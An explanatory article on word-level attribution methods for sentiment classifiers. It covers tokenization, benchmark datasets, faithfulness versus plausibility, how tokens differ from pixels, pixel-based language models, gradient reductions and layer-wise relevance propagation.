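# Word importance in sentiment classifiers: how attribution scores are assigned to tokens, and why text has no equivalent of the pixel

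## Sentiment classifiers and attribution scores

A sentiment classifier sorts text by the opinion it expresses, most often into positive and negative. An attribution method gives each part of a text a score for its contribution to one of the classifier's predictions. Software usually shows the scores as a heat-map, with a stronger colour behind words with larger scores. Researchers developed many of these methods for images. To apply them to text, they have to decide what counts as a part, what it means for a word to be absent, and how to turn a long vector of scores into one number per word. Those decisions depend on how the classifier turns text into numbers.

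### From a review to a probability

*Behind the pipeline*, a chapter of the online course from the machine-learning company Hugging Face, follows the one-line review "I hate this so much!" through a small sentiment model and shows the numbers at each stage.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model receives: "i", "hate", "this", "so", "much" and "!". Every token here is a whole word or a punctuation mark, but the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces called subwords. In a Stanford tutorial, for example, "Hugging" becomes "Hu" and "##gging". The tokenizer then adds a special token at each end and replaces every token with its integer index in a fixed vocabulary. The review becomes 101, 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172, 999, 102, where 5223 stands for "hate". Because the example processes this review together with a 16-token sentence, the tokenizer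 also appends eight padding tokens with the index 0. It supplies a second list, of ones and zeros, to mark which positions hold real text.

The model looks up each index in a table to get an embedding, a vector of real numbers (768 in this model). Its layers transform these vectors, and a small final component, the head, reduces the result to one logit per class. A logit is a raw score with no fixed range. Here the logits are 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive. The softmax function exponentiates both logits and divides each exponential by the sum of the two, which gives a probability of 0.9995 for negative and 0.0005 for positive.

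That result depends only on the difference between the two logits, 7.52, which is the log-odds of the negative class. Many two-class models have a single output that produces the log-odds *z* directly, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts it into a probability. When the probability is close to 0 or 1, even a large change in the log-odds changes it very little. If an edit to the review lowered the log-odds from 7.5 to 5.5, the probability would fall only from 0.9995 to 0.996. A word's attribution score can therefore be quite different for the logit than for the probability.

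The indices 101 and 102 belong to two of the five special tokens that matter for attribution. The names are those of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many later classifiers copy:

- [CLS] opens the sequence. It corresponds to no word, and the head takes its final vector as a summary of the text.
- [SEP] closes a text, or separates two texts that the model receives together.
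- [PAD] fills a short text up to a required length.
- [UNK] stands in for anything the vocabulary lacks.
- [MASK] hides a word during pre-training, when the model learns to guess what stood there. Attribution methods borrow it to blank words out.

The evidence on attribution covers three architectures, which differ in how they compute the logit from the embeddings. In a convolutional network, filters slide along the sequence and compute one number for each window of neighbouring words. The classifier in a tutorial from Captum, a software library for attribution, has filters of several widths. It keeps only each filter's highest number in the review, and one linear layer combines these maxima into a logit. A window that produces none of the maxima has no effect on the output. An LSTM processes the tokens one at a time, updating an internal state at each step, so early words affect the output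 only through what remains of them in that state. The bidirectional version processes the text in both directions. A BERT-style transformer uses attention, which makes the vector at every position a weighted mixture of information from all positions in each layer. *Pre-training Universal Language Representation* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the vector at [CLS] goes to the classifier after the last layer. By then the vector at the position of "hate" no longer represents "hate" alone, which is one reason many methods trace the output back to the input embeddings.

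### SST-2 and IMDB

Most of the experiments use one of two collections of English film reviews. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced the first in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They parsed review excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes, which gave 11,855 sentences and, within them, 215,154 distinct phrases, down to single words. Three people rated each phrase on a 25-position slider that started at neutral. They saw the phrases in random order so that the rest of the sentence would not influence their ratings. Most raters stopped at one of a few marked positions, so five classes, from very negative to very positive, capture most of the variation.

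Sentiment labels on individual words are unusual, and they make a poor answer key for attribution. Most of the short phrases were labeled neutral, and strong sentiment tended to appear only in longer ones. Socher and colleagues give the example of "not very good", in which "not" and "very" are neutral, "good" is positive, "very good" is very positive, and the whole phrase is negative. The label on "good" records its tone in isolation, while an attribution score should measure how "good" affected a particular model's output in a particular sentence, which could well be different.

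SST-2 is the two-class version of this treebank. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, includes it with about 67,000 training examples and 1,800 test examples. The paper describes the labels as sentence-level only, but there are more than five times as many training examples as sentences in the treebank, so the training file must also contain phrases. An average SST-2 input has about 20 tokens, according to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which compares attribution methods on text classifiers.

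*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced the second collection, usually called IMDB after the film website. It has 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, which Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page describes as "highly polar". These are whole reviews, about ten times as long as an SST-2 sentence. According to the README file in Hugging Face's copy of *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the labels come from the reviewers' own ratings, so nobody had to read the reviews to judge their tone. A review counts as negative if its writer gave the film 4 points or fewer out of 10 and as positive if the writer gave 7 or more. The compilers left out everything in between. They also put different films in the training and test sets so that memorising titles would not help a model. But some reviewers repeat their rating in the text, where a string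 such as "7/10" reveals the label.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, BERT reached 93.1% accuracy on SST-2 and 93.5% on IMDB, while a bidirectional LSTM reached 87.8% and 91.9%.

### One number per token

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, give a definition that fits nearly all the methods. An attribution method is a function *A* that takes a model *M*, a class *c* and a single text *x* with tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and returns one score for each token:

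*A*(*M*, *x*, *c*) = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ)

Attribution scores are also called "saliency", "relevance" or "importance" scores. The definition includes the class because one token can have a different score for each class. For example, "hate" may score highly for the negative class and well below zero for the positive one. Scores also apply only to the text they were computed for, so a high score for "hate" in one review doesn't establish its score in another.

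The definition doesn't specify what the score measures, and there are at least three possibilities. It could be sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if the word's embedding changed very slightly. It could be how much the output changes when the word is removed. Or it could be the token's share of the total difference between the output on the text and the output on a neutral input, called the baseline, with the method dividing that whole difference among the tokens.

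*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an example in which sensitivity differs from the other two. A function of one variable rises from 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays flat. At the input *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so a method that reports the slope gives the variable a score of 0, even though the variable alone accounts for the output's change from 0 to 1. Something similar can happen when a classifier's predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1.

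When a model has two variables, the effect of removing a word can differ from the credit the word receives. Suppose a model's evidence for "negative" is min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1), where *x*₁ is 2 if the review contains "dull" and 0 otherwise, and *x*₂ does the same for "tedious". If a review contains both words, removing either one leaves the evidence at 1, even though either word alone would raise it from 0 to 1.

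| Question | Score of "dull" when it appears alone | Score of "dull" when "tedious" appears too |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a small change | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output without the word | 1 | 0 |
| Credit for the output | 1 | ½ |

Either word is enough on its own, so deleting "dull" from a review that contains both changes nothing. The credit of ½ follows from the Shapley value, which *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes as a feature's average marginal contribution over all possible subsets of features. "Dull" adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if "tedious" is already there, so the average is ½. Every entry in the table is correct, and a reader who sees only a heat-map cannot tell which row it came from.

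*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls sensitivity scores local and scores relative to a baseline global, and argues that an explanation usually calls for the global kind. (Elsewhere, "global" often means an explanation of the whole model.) *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) supports the argument with a regression example in which gradients gave each variable with a linear effect a score close to 1 throughout, however much the variable had contributed to the prediction. Global scores seem right to methodologists who want to explain an outcome, though someone who wants to know where a model's output is easy to change may find sensitivity useful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that researchers should compare the two kinds separately.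 When two methods disagree about a review, one of them may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose an IMDB review reads "Slow in places, but a moving film. 7 / 10", and the classifier labels it positive. The classifier may have relied almost entirely on the rating, though most people would probably highlight "moving" if asked which words matter.

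There is good evidence that models do this. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a program that searches for a small, fluent edit that reverses a classifier's prediction, and ran it on an IMDB classifier with 95.9% accuracy. One review praised the acting, the characters and the humour and ended with "7/10". The program changed this to "4/10" and left the praise alone, and the prediction flipped to negative. To see whether this was typical, they took the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, in which the edit amounted to at most 5% of the review's length, and identified the tokens the program edited more often than their frequency would predict. When it turned positive predictions negative, the tokens it removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". When it turned negative predictions positive, "4/10" came first.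 The result shows that the model learned this shortcut, but not how many of its predictions depend on it, because reviews with very small edits are where such a shortcut is most likely to appear.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. If a model relies on the rating, a highlight on "moving" is plausible but unfaithful, while a highlight on "7 / 10" is faithful even if readers find it unsatisfying.

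Readers therefore cannot check whether highlights are faithful to the model's reasoning by judging whether they look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heat-maps and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Atanasova and colleagues accordingly measure agreement with human highlights and faithfulness separately. One way to test faithfulness is to plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether an attribution method finds it.

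Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always fail to match the model on some input. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

### What the scores are for

How faithful attribution scores need to be depends on who uses them. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, found that papers often leave the purpose unstated, and that the implied user is usually a developer who wants to know which tokens mattered most to a prediction. For a developer, the scores are most useful for finding shortcuts like the ratings in IMDB reviews. A test set from the same source contains the same ratings, so accuracy alone will not expose the problem, but a faithful heat-map might. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* cites cases in medical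 imaging where heat-maps revealed that classifiers were using doctors' marks on the images to predict disease. Once developers know of such a shortcut, they can fix both the data and the model.

Other people want an explanation of one result. A user may want to know why a system classified a message as hostile. Merely plausible highlights may satisfy someone who uses them to speed up the manual annotation of texts, but not an auditor. Atanasova and colleagues mention medical diagnosis and judicial sentencing as fields where explanations have exposed flaws or biases, and they cite the European Union's 2016 data-protection regulation, whose preamble refers to a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They write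 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it and the consequences are legal.

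## How a token differs from a pixel

The usual explanation for why image methods transfer badly to text is that text has no equivalent of the pixel. This claim rests on five premises. First, a pixel's value is a quantity, while a token's index is a label. Second, a pixel can change by a small amount, but a word can't. Third, images have a conventional blank and text doesn't. Fourth, blanking a pixel leaves the rest of the picture as it was, while deleting a word disturbs the sentence. Fifth, the pixel grid comes with the image, while token boundaries depend on the tokenizer. Some of these premises are much stronger than others, and a few of the problems they attribute to text also occur in images.

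### Labels and small steps

In a greyscale image, each pixel holds a number for its brightness, so it makes sense to ask how the classifier's output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to that number, measures this. A token's index only marks its place in the vocabulary. The index of "hate" is 5223, and the token at 5224 is the next entry, not a slightly stronger form of "hate". Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that a gradient with respect to a token index is meaningless.

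Software can't compute a gradient with respect to a token itself, but it can compute one with respect to the numbers in the token's embedding. Kim and colleagues write that a pixel corresponds to a token, and the comparison holds up fairly well if a token counts as one pixel with 768 channels. A colour pixel is a small vector, with values for red, green and blue, and image methods have to reduce it to one number too. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), which compares models that match images to descriptions, takes the absolute gradient and reduces it across the three channels. Text methods also reduce across channels, but they have many more of them. Kim and colleagues warn that positive and negative scores on different dimensions can cancel when added, giving an important word a score of zero. That could also happen with a pixel's three channels.

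The analogy is weaker for small steps. With 256 levels per channel, a colour pixel has about 16.7 million possible values, all of them colours. BERT's vocabulary has a little over 30,000 tokens, so only that many points in its 768-dimensional embedding space correspond to tokens. A small step away from the embedding of "good" leads to a point that no text can produce. The gradient correctly describes how the model's output would change there, but it may not predict the output for "decent" or "great", whose embeddings are some distance away.

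Integrated gradients, one of the most common attribution methods, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral input to the real one. For a photograph and a black baseline, the points on that line are dimmer versions of the photograph. For a sentence, they are rows of vectors that match no words, and Enguehard (2023) warns in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that such a row may have no clear meaning. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Sanyal and Ren (2021) proposed replacing the straight line with a path through the embeddings of actual words. Enguehard compared the two versions by hiding the 20% of words with the highest scores and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. For BERT on SST-2, the drop was 0.345 with the straight line and 0.287 with the path through words. The straight line also produced the larger drop for two other models and on two other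 sets of film reviews.

Enguehard takes this as evidence that the discreteness of words isn't an important factor in explaining a language model. But Sanyal and Ren had found the opposite ranking, and the comparison changed when Enguehard used [MASK] as the neutral input, so this finding may depend on which input is used. The result still shows that a path through real words isn't automatically better.

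Sturmfels and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that interpolated images, such as half-dimmed photographs, also generally lie outside the data the model learned from. But a person can look at a dimmed photograph and see what is still visible in it, whereas nobody can read a sentence made of vectors halfway to zero.

### Blanks and gaps

Enguehard calls black a natural baseline for images because a black image contains no information, but says that a text baseline isn't guaranteed to be free of information. The embedding of [PAD], a common choice, might be close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning.

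Sturmfels and colleagues show that black is not a neutral baseline for images either. Integrated gradients multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no credit, however much the classifier relied on it. In a picture of a killer whale, the black parts of the whale go unhighlighted. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour. In their medical example, a patient has a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal, but the method gives blood sugar no importance if the baseline is also zero.

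They try several replacements: the image farthest from the original, a blurred copy, and two kinds of random noise. Each has a drawback. The farthest image, for example, still contains a lot of information about the original, and blurring favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. They do not name a best baseline.

Text may be slightly better off than images on this point. A token automatically gets a score of zero only if its embedding matches the baseline in all 768 dimensions, which is unlikely for a real word, whereas black pixels are common. But a bad baseline is harder to notice in text, because people can see which parts of a photograph are black but not which words have embeddings near the [PAD] vector.

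Deleting "not" from "not a good film" moves every later word up one place. Replacing it with a placeholder prevents the shift, so this difference from pixels depends on how the word is removed. The placeholder can still produce a sentence unlike any in the model's training data. Kim and colleagues give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowers the probability to 0.890, although the comma conveys almost nothing about the film. Sturmfels and colleagues report that critics of pixel removal make the same complaint about images with parts blanked out.

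A better contrast is that a pixel is usually easier to infer from its surroundings than a word is. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a model can often do without one of them. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that removing pixels one by one may be "rather meaningless" for this reason, and they also test removing a whole box. A word can sometimes be inferred from context too, as the comma probably can. But in "not a good film", the "not" can't be inferred from the rest of the sentence. Deleting it leaves a grammatical sentence that makes the opposite claim, whereas blanking part of a photograph usually leaves the same scene with less detail.

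### Who draws the boundaries

One tokenizer splits "Hugging" into two tokens, and another might not. People seldom read image scores pixel by pixel, even though the pixel grid looks more objective than a tokenizer's splits. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) describes XRAI, which combines pixel scores within segments of the image to reduce the effect of outliers. The choice of segments then affects the result much as the choice of tokens does.

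Many recent image models cut the picture into square patches and turn each patch into a vector, instead of working on single pixels. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) defines its scores per patch for that reason. The grid can distort the scores. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) describes how evidence from a wide region can end up on a single grid cell, which leaves a fragmented map. It combines maps from several transformed versions of the image so that the result depends less on where the grid lines fall.

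English text has an advantage here. Spaces mark words, which most readers accept as units, so there is an obvious level at which to report the scores. No such convention exists for the parts of a photograph. (Chinese and Japanese writing doesn't put spaces between words, so the advantage is smaller there.)

### Models that read rendered text

A model that reads text as a picture can test whether the trouble with text is simply a lack of pixels. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduces one called PIXEL. A program draws the text on a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 pixels wide, then cuts the strip into 529 square patches. The model has no vocabulary and learns by reconstructing patches hidden during training. With a classification head, it reaches 89.6% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 92.6% for BERT.

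PIXEL's inputs are real quantities, so a gradient with respect to one pixel is well defined. It measures how the output would change if that pixel became slightly darker. To score a patch, a method still has to reduce 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3) to one, and 768 happens to be the size of BERT's embeddings too.

Small steps are now possible, but they change the shape of the letters, so "good" is close to "food" and far from "excellent". A slight visual change mostly leaves the word as it was. When Rust and colleagues replaced letters with characters that look almost the same, PIXEL's accuracy at labelling parts of speech stayed above 92%, while BERT's fell to 38%.

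Larger changes don't lead smoothly from one word to another either. *PHD* (2023) introduces a similar model for scanned historical newspapers. When two words are both likely to fill a gap, the model may draw them on top of each other, producing a blur. The image halfway between "good" and "poor" in pixel space is a smudge, and neither it nor the point halfway between their embeddings is a mildly positive word.

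Text rendered as an image can be removed gradually. In *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models*, Li, Alhajeri and Kuribayashi (2026) blur the words to the right of the current one to imitate what readers glimpse before looking at them directly. They use the model to predict reading times and skipped words, not to explain a classifier, but someone could fade out a word in the same way to score its importance. Partly fading "good" would make the word harder to read without making the praise weaker.

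A blank baseline is no easier to find when text is rendered as an image. PIXEL uses black patches as separators and to mark the end of the text, so an all-black baseline would be a row of end markers. White is a better candidate because white patches after the end marker are padding. But integrated gradients with a white baseline would give every white pixel a score of zero, including those between words. Whiting out a word keeps the others in place but still leaves the sentence broken or its meaning reversed.

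How patch scores relate to words depends heavily on the layout. In PIXEL's standard rendering, a patch often overlaps two words. Rust and colleagues note that this hurts the model when it has to extract an answer from a passage, because the answer may begin in the middle of a patch and the model then returns stray characters. A score on such a patch belongs partly to each word, but there is no way to tell from the score how to divide it. Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pixology*, show that the word "cool" falls into different patches when it stands alone and when it appears in a sentence. BERT receives the word's identity as input, while PIXEL has to work it out. Using small classifiers trained on each layer's vectors, Tatariya and colleagues find mostly visual information in the lower layers and more grammar and meaning higher up. A score on the input patches therefore shows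 which parts of the image mattered, but the reader has to infer how the model interpreted them.

Designers have responded by making patches more like tokens. Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023), in *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, compare four ways of rendering text. One method puts at most two characters in each patch and never lets a patch cross a word boundary. It improved performance on sentence-level tasks and let a model with 22 million parameters match the original 86-million-parameter model. With this method, a word's score is the sum of its patches' scores, much as Li and colleagues sum the reconstruction errors over a word's patches to measure how hard the word was to predict. Researchers still have to choose how to divide the text into patches and how to combine the patch scores.

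The published heat-maps for these models are modest evidence. Rust and colleagues show three for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and report that the highlighted regions stay similarly clear when look-alike characters replace most of the letters. In its main text, *PHD* shows a success and a failure on eighteenth-century newspaper adverts. Both papers present the maps as illustrations and leave open whether they are faithful.

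Newer systems make word-level scores harder to obtain. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) feeds pages to a language model as images in order to save computation, and reports 7 to 20 times fewer tokens than the text itself would need. At that rate one visual token covers several words, and a score on it can't separate "not" from "good". (The ratio is a design choice. In *See the Text* (2025) an average patch holds only about 1.1 English tokens.)

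These systems also seem to guess some words from context. When Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026, *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*) corrupted the meaning of the text in the images so that context no longer helped, DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy dropped from about 90% to 20%. If a model fills in predictable words this way, erasing the pixels of such a word may barely change the prediction, even when the word matters to it.

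Attention maps need particular care because raw attention weights can be highest on parts of an image where there is nothing to read. *Hawkeye* (2026) studies two vision-language models on hard-to-read text and finds that two or three patches without any content receive 41% of the attention in the smaller model and 32% in the larger one.

### An image mask applied to embeddings

Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) adapt an image method to tokens in *What You Read Is What You Classify*. In the original method (Stalder and colleagues, 2022), a second network called the Explainer learns to produce a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the pixels where the mask values are low. The classifier, whose weights stay fixed, then receives the darkened image.

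A mask value of 0.25 can darken a pixel but can't do anything sensible to a token index. Berman and colleagues therefore multiply the token's embedding, using the same value for every dimension, so that the vector becomes shorter and keeps its direction. This is the idea of the token as a many-channelled pixel, put to work. The Explainer learns by minimising a sum of four penalties:

- the classifier's error on the masked sequence;
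- the classifier's confidence on the inverted mask, where each value *m* becomes 1 − *m*, so that no useful evidence stays hidden;
- the size of the revealed area, with an extra charge if it is too large or too small;
- the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours continuous stretches.

The method was tested on DNA. The classifier assigns sequences of 1,500 bases, split into tokens of six bases each, to groups of organisms at three levels. The table gives its balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally.

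| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom (4 classes) | Phylum (55) | Genus (1,878) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.65% |
| Masked | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Inverted mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |

In the first three rows, the masked sequences keep nearly all the accuracy and the inverted ones lose most of it, so the masks do capture evidence the classifier uses. The last row shows a problem with reading the mask as a simple highlight, where each token is either marked or not. When rounding hides every token with a value below 0.5, accuracy on the four superkingdoms falls by 22 percentage points, so the hidden tokens were evidently still helping. And since two-thirds of the mask values are above 0.5, the mask doesn't narrow the evidence down very far.

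The lack of a blank token also caused a problem in the experiment. The classifier averages the final vectors of all tokens, and masking the whole sequence did not make it assign equal probability to every class. The researchers had to apply the mask a second time, just before the averaging.

The preference for continuous stretches comes from images, where an object usually covers an area. Berman and colleagues count it as a failure when other methods highlight scattered tokens, because people find the result hard to interpret. But a sentiment classifier may rely on a "not" near the start of a review and a "7/10" at the end, in which case a scattered highlight is faithful to the classifier. They leave text to future work, so the method's performance on reviews is unknown.

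### Which premises survive

The premise about small steps holds up best, because no word has other words a tiny distance away, even when the model's input is real pixels. The premise about deletion partly holds. A placeholder or a patch of white keeps the other words in position, but removing a word can still leave a sentence with a different meaning. The premise about labels is true of token indices but stops mattering once a method works on embeddings.

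Choosing a baseline and choosing a unit are problems for images as well as text. Black is only a conventional baseline, and it can hide the importance of dark pixels. Patches and segments are as much a designer's choice as subwords are. Nothing in the mathematics therefore prevents an image method from running on a sentiment classifier. Interpreting the results is harder, because many of the altered inputs the method relies on don't correspond to any sentence a person could write.

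## Gradients, relevance propagation and attention weights

Gradient methods differentiate the classifier's output with respect to every number in each token's embedding. One backward pass gives every token in a review one slope per embedding dimension. The usual ways of reducing these slopes to a single score per token can give different results for whether a word matters and which class it supports.

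### Reducing the gradient to one score

Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings. One word in a review has the embedding (1, 0.5), and the gradient of the positive class's logit with respect to that embedding is (0.6, −0.8).

| Reduction | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm: add the absolute values | 0.6 + 0.8 | 1.4 |
| L2 norm: add the squares and take the square root | √(0.36 + 0.64) | 1.0 |
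| Mean: average the values with their signs | (0.6 − 0.8) / 2 | −0.1 |
| Gradient times input: multiply by the embedding, dimension by dimension, and add | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.2 |

The same word is important, slightly negative or slightly positive, depending on the reduction.

Both norms measure sensitivity. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a very small distance in any direction. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when every dimension can shift up or down by the same small amount. Many papers use close variants, such as the mean of the absolute values, which ranks words exactly as the L1 norm does, and the sum of the squares, which ranks them as the L2 norm does.

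The mean also measures sensitivity, but only to a change that raises all the dimensions by the same amount, and nothing in training makes that direction meaningful. Reversing the sign of the second dimension throughout the embedding table, and of the weights applied to it, would not change the model's predictions. But the gradient in the example would become (0.6, 0.8), and the mean would jump from −0.1 to 0.7. The norms would stay the same, and so would gradient times input, because the embedding's second value also changes sign.

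Gradient times input is the only one of the four that estimates a contribution. It approximates how much the output would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. The score is exact in a linear model but can be far off in a deep network. It is also debatable whether a vector of zeros adequately represents a missing word.

A norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish words that support a class from words that count against it. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, had this problem when they scored words by the sum of squared gradients. Their model was an LSTM trained on the five sentiment classes of the Stanford treebank. In "it's neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be", "thrilling" got a comparatively high score for the class "very negative". When they ranked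 every word in the 2,210 test sentences by its score for "very positive", the top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". The output was sensitive to those words, but the scores don't show in which direction. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, use gradient times input instead of absolute gradients because absolute gradients lack this direction.

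A drawback of keeping the sign is that positive and negative dimensions can cancel. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) measured how closely a method's scores for matching words agree when a text is translated from English into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. The task was judging whether one sentence follows from another. With gradient times input, averaging the 768 products gave a correlation of 0.06, while taking their L2 norm gave 0.72. With absolute gradients, which have no negative values and so cannot cancel, both reductions gave 0.57.

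Changing one line of code made a very large difference, but this doesn't show that the norm is more faithful. In the same test, a method that reports only the size of a layer's activations, without reference to the prediction, reached 0.70. Scores can evidently agree across translations without showing how a word contributed to the prediction.

### Logits, probabilities and saturation

The user also has to decide which output to differentiate. For a classifier with a single sigmoid output, the choice between logit and probability doesn't affect the ranking of words. If *z* is the log-odds and *p* the probability, the chain rule gives, for dimension *k* of any token's embedding *e*,

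∂*p*/∂*e*ₖ = *p*(1 − *p*) · ∂*z*/∂*e*ₖ

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is positive and depends on the review as a whole, so it multiplies every token's score by the same amount under all four reductions. A heat-map scaled to its largest score therefore looks the same with or without the factor.

The raw sizes differ greatly, however. The factor is at most 0.25, when the model is undecided, and falls to about 0.00055 at log-odds of 7.5. Averaging a word's probability gradients over many reviews therefore gives a result that mostly reflects the reviews the model was unsure about.

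When a two-class model has one logit per class, the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so probability gradients rank words in the same order as the gradient of that difference. The gradient of the "negative" logit alone may rank them differently, because a word that raises both logits equally can have a large gradient for each without affecting the probability.

A function saturates when it flattens out, so that further evidence hardly changes its value. Saturation at the final sigmoid doesn't affect the ranking of words, and differentiating the logit avoids it. Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem because it affects only some words. In the earlier example with "dull" and "tedious", the logit is flat and both words have a gradient of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by the embedding. A trivial word with a small gradient then outranks the two words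 that determined the prediction. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a neutral input, and relevance propagation by not relying on the gradient.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit of one class among the input words. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to compute how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's predictions, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes. The method starts with the logit, which it calls relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. A conservation rule keeps the total relevance the same in every layer, so the scores of the words add up to the logit.

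Most of the work happens at weighted sums. If a neuron computes *z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ + *b*ⱼ and has relevance *R*ⱼ, then input *i* receives the share it supplied:

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = (*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

Take a neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 4 and −1, and a bias of 1. Its value is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. If its relevance is also 3, the first input receives 4 and the second receives −2. The remaining 1 belongs to the bias. Arras and colleagues let the biases absorb such amounts by default, which makes conservation only approximate. In a variant they divide the bias equally between the inputs, which here gives 4.5 and −1.5 and restores the total. (They also add a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero.)

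LRP passes relevance back through an activation function unchanged, a step that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the identity rule. A saturated tanh unit has a slope near zero, but its output is close to 1 or −1, so LRP can still pass all of the unit's relevance back to its inputs.

An LSTM also multiplies values by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each value gets through. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the value and none to the gate, reasoning that the gate has already had its effect by shrinking the value. This convention is reasonable, but a word gets no credit for opening or closing a gate, even when that is its main effect.

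The resulting heat-maps contain both positive and negative scores, so "romantic" and "thrilling" now count as evidence against the class "very negative". A negator's score depends on the word it negates. "N't" before "waste" and "not" before "horrible" count against "very negative", while the same negators before "worth" or "good" count in its favour. The ten highest-scoring words for "very positive" include "funnier", "charm" and "excellent", but also "wall".

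These examples don't show that LRP is better than gradients in general, because they compare a signed score with a squared one. Gradient times input would have been a fairer comparison. Heat-maps that make sense to a reader are evidence of plausibility. The LSTM was also only 82.9% accurate at telling positive from negative. Arras and colleagues also report better quantitative results for LRP than for squared gradients. A follow-up by Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, widened the comparison to several methods and added a toy arithmetic task as a sanity check.

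In *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) compared LRP with signed gradients, using a convolutional network trained on Yelp reviews. They summed each embedding dimension's scores over the whole review, then set the highest-scoring dimensions to zero. Removing the top 100 dimensions by LRP score cut accuracy on positive reviews to 6.7%, compared with 97.9% for the top 100 by gradient and 96.3% for 100 random dimensions. On negative reviews, accuracy after removal by LRP score was 97.7%, no lower than after random removal. A likely reason is that the damaged model defaults to "negative", so it would classify those reviews correctly whichever dimensions were removed. The result is impressive only for positive reviews, and it concerns embedding dimensions rather than words, so it supports LRP's word scores only indirectly.

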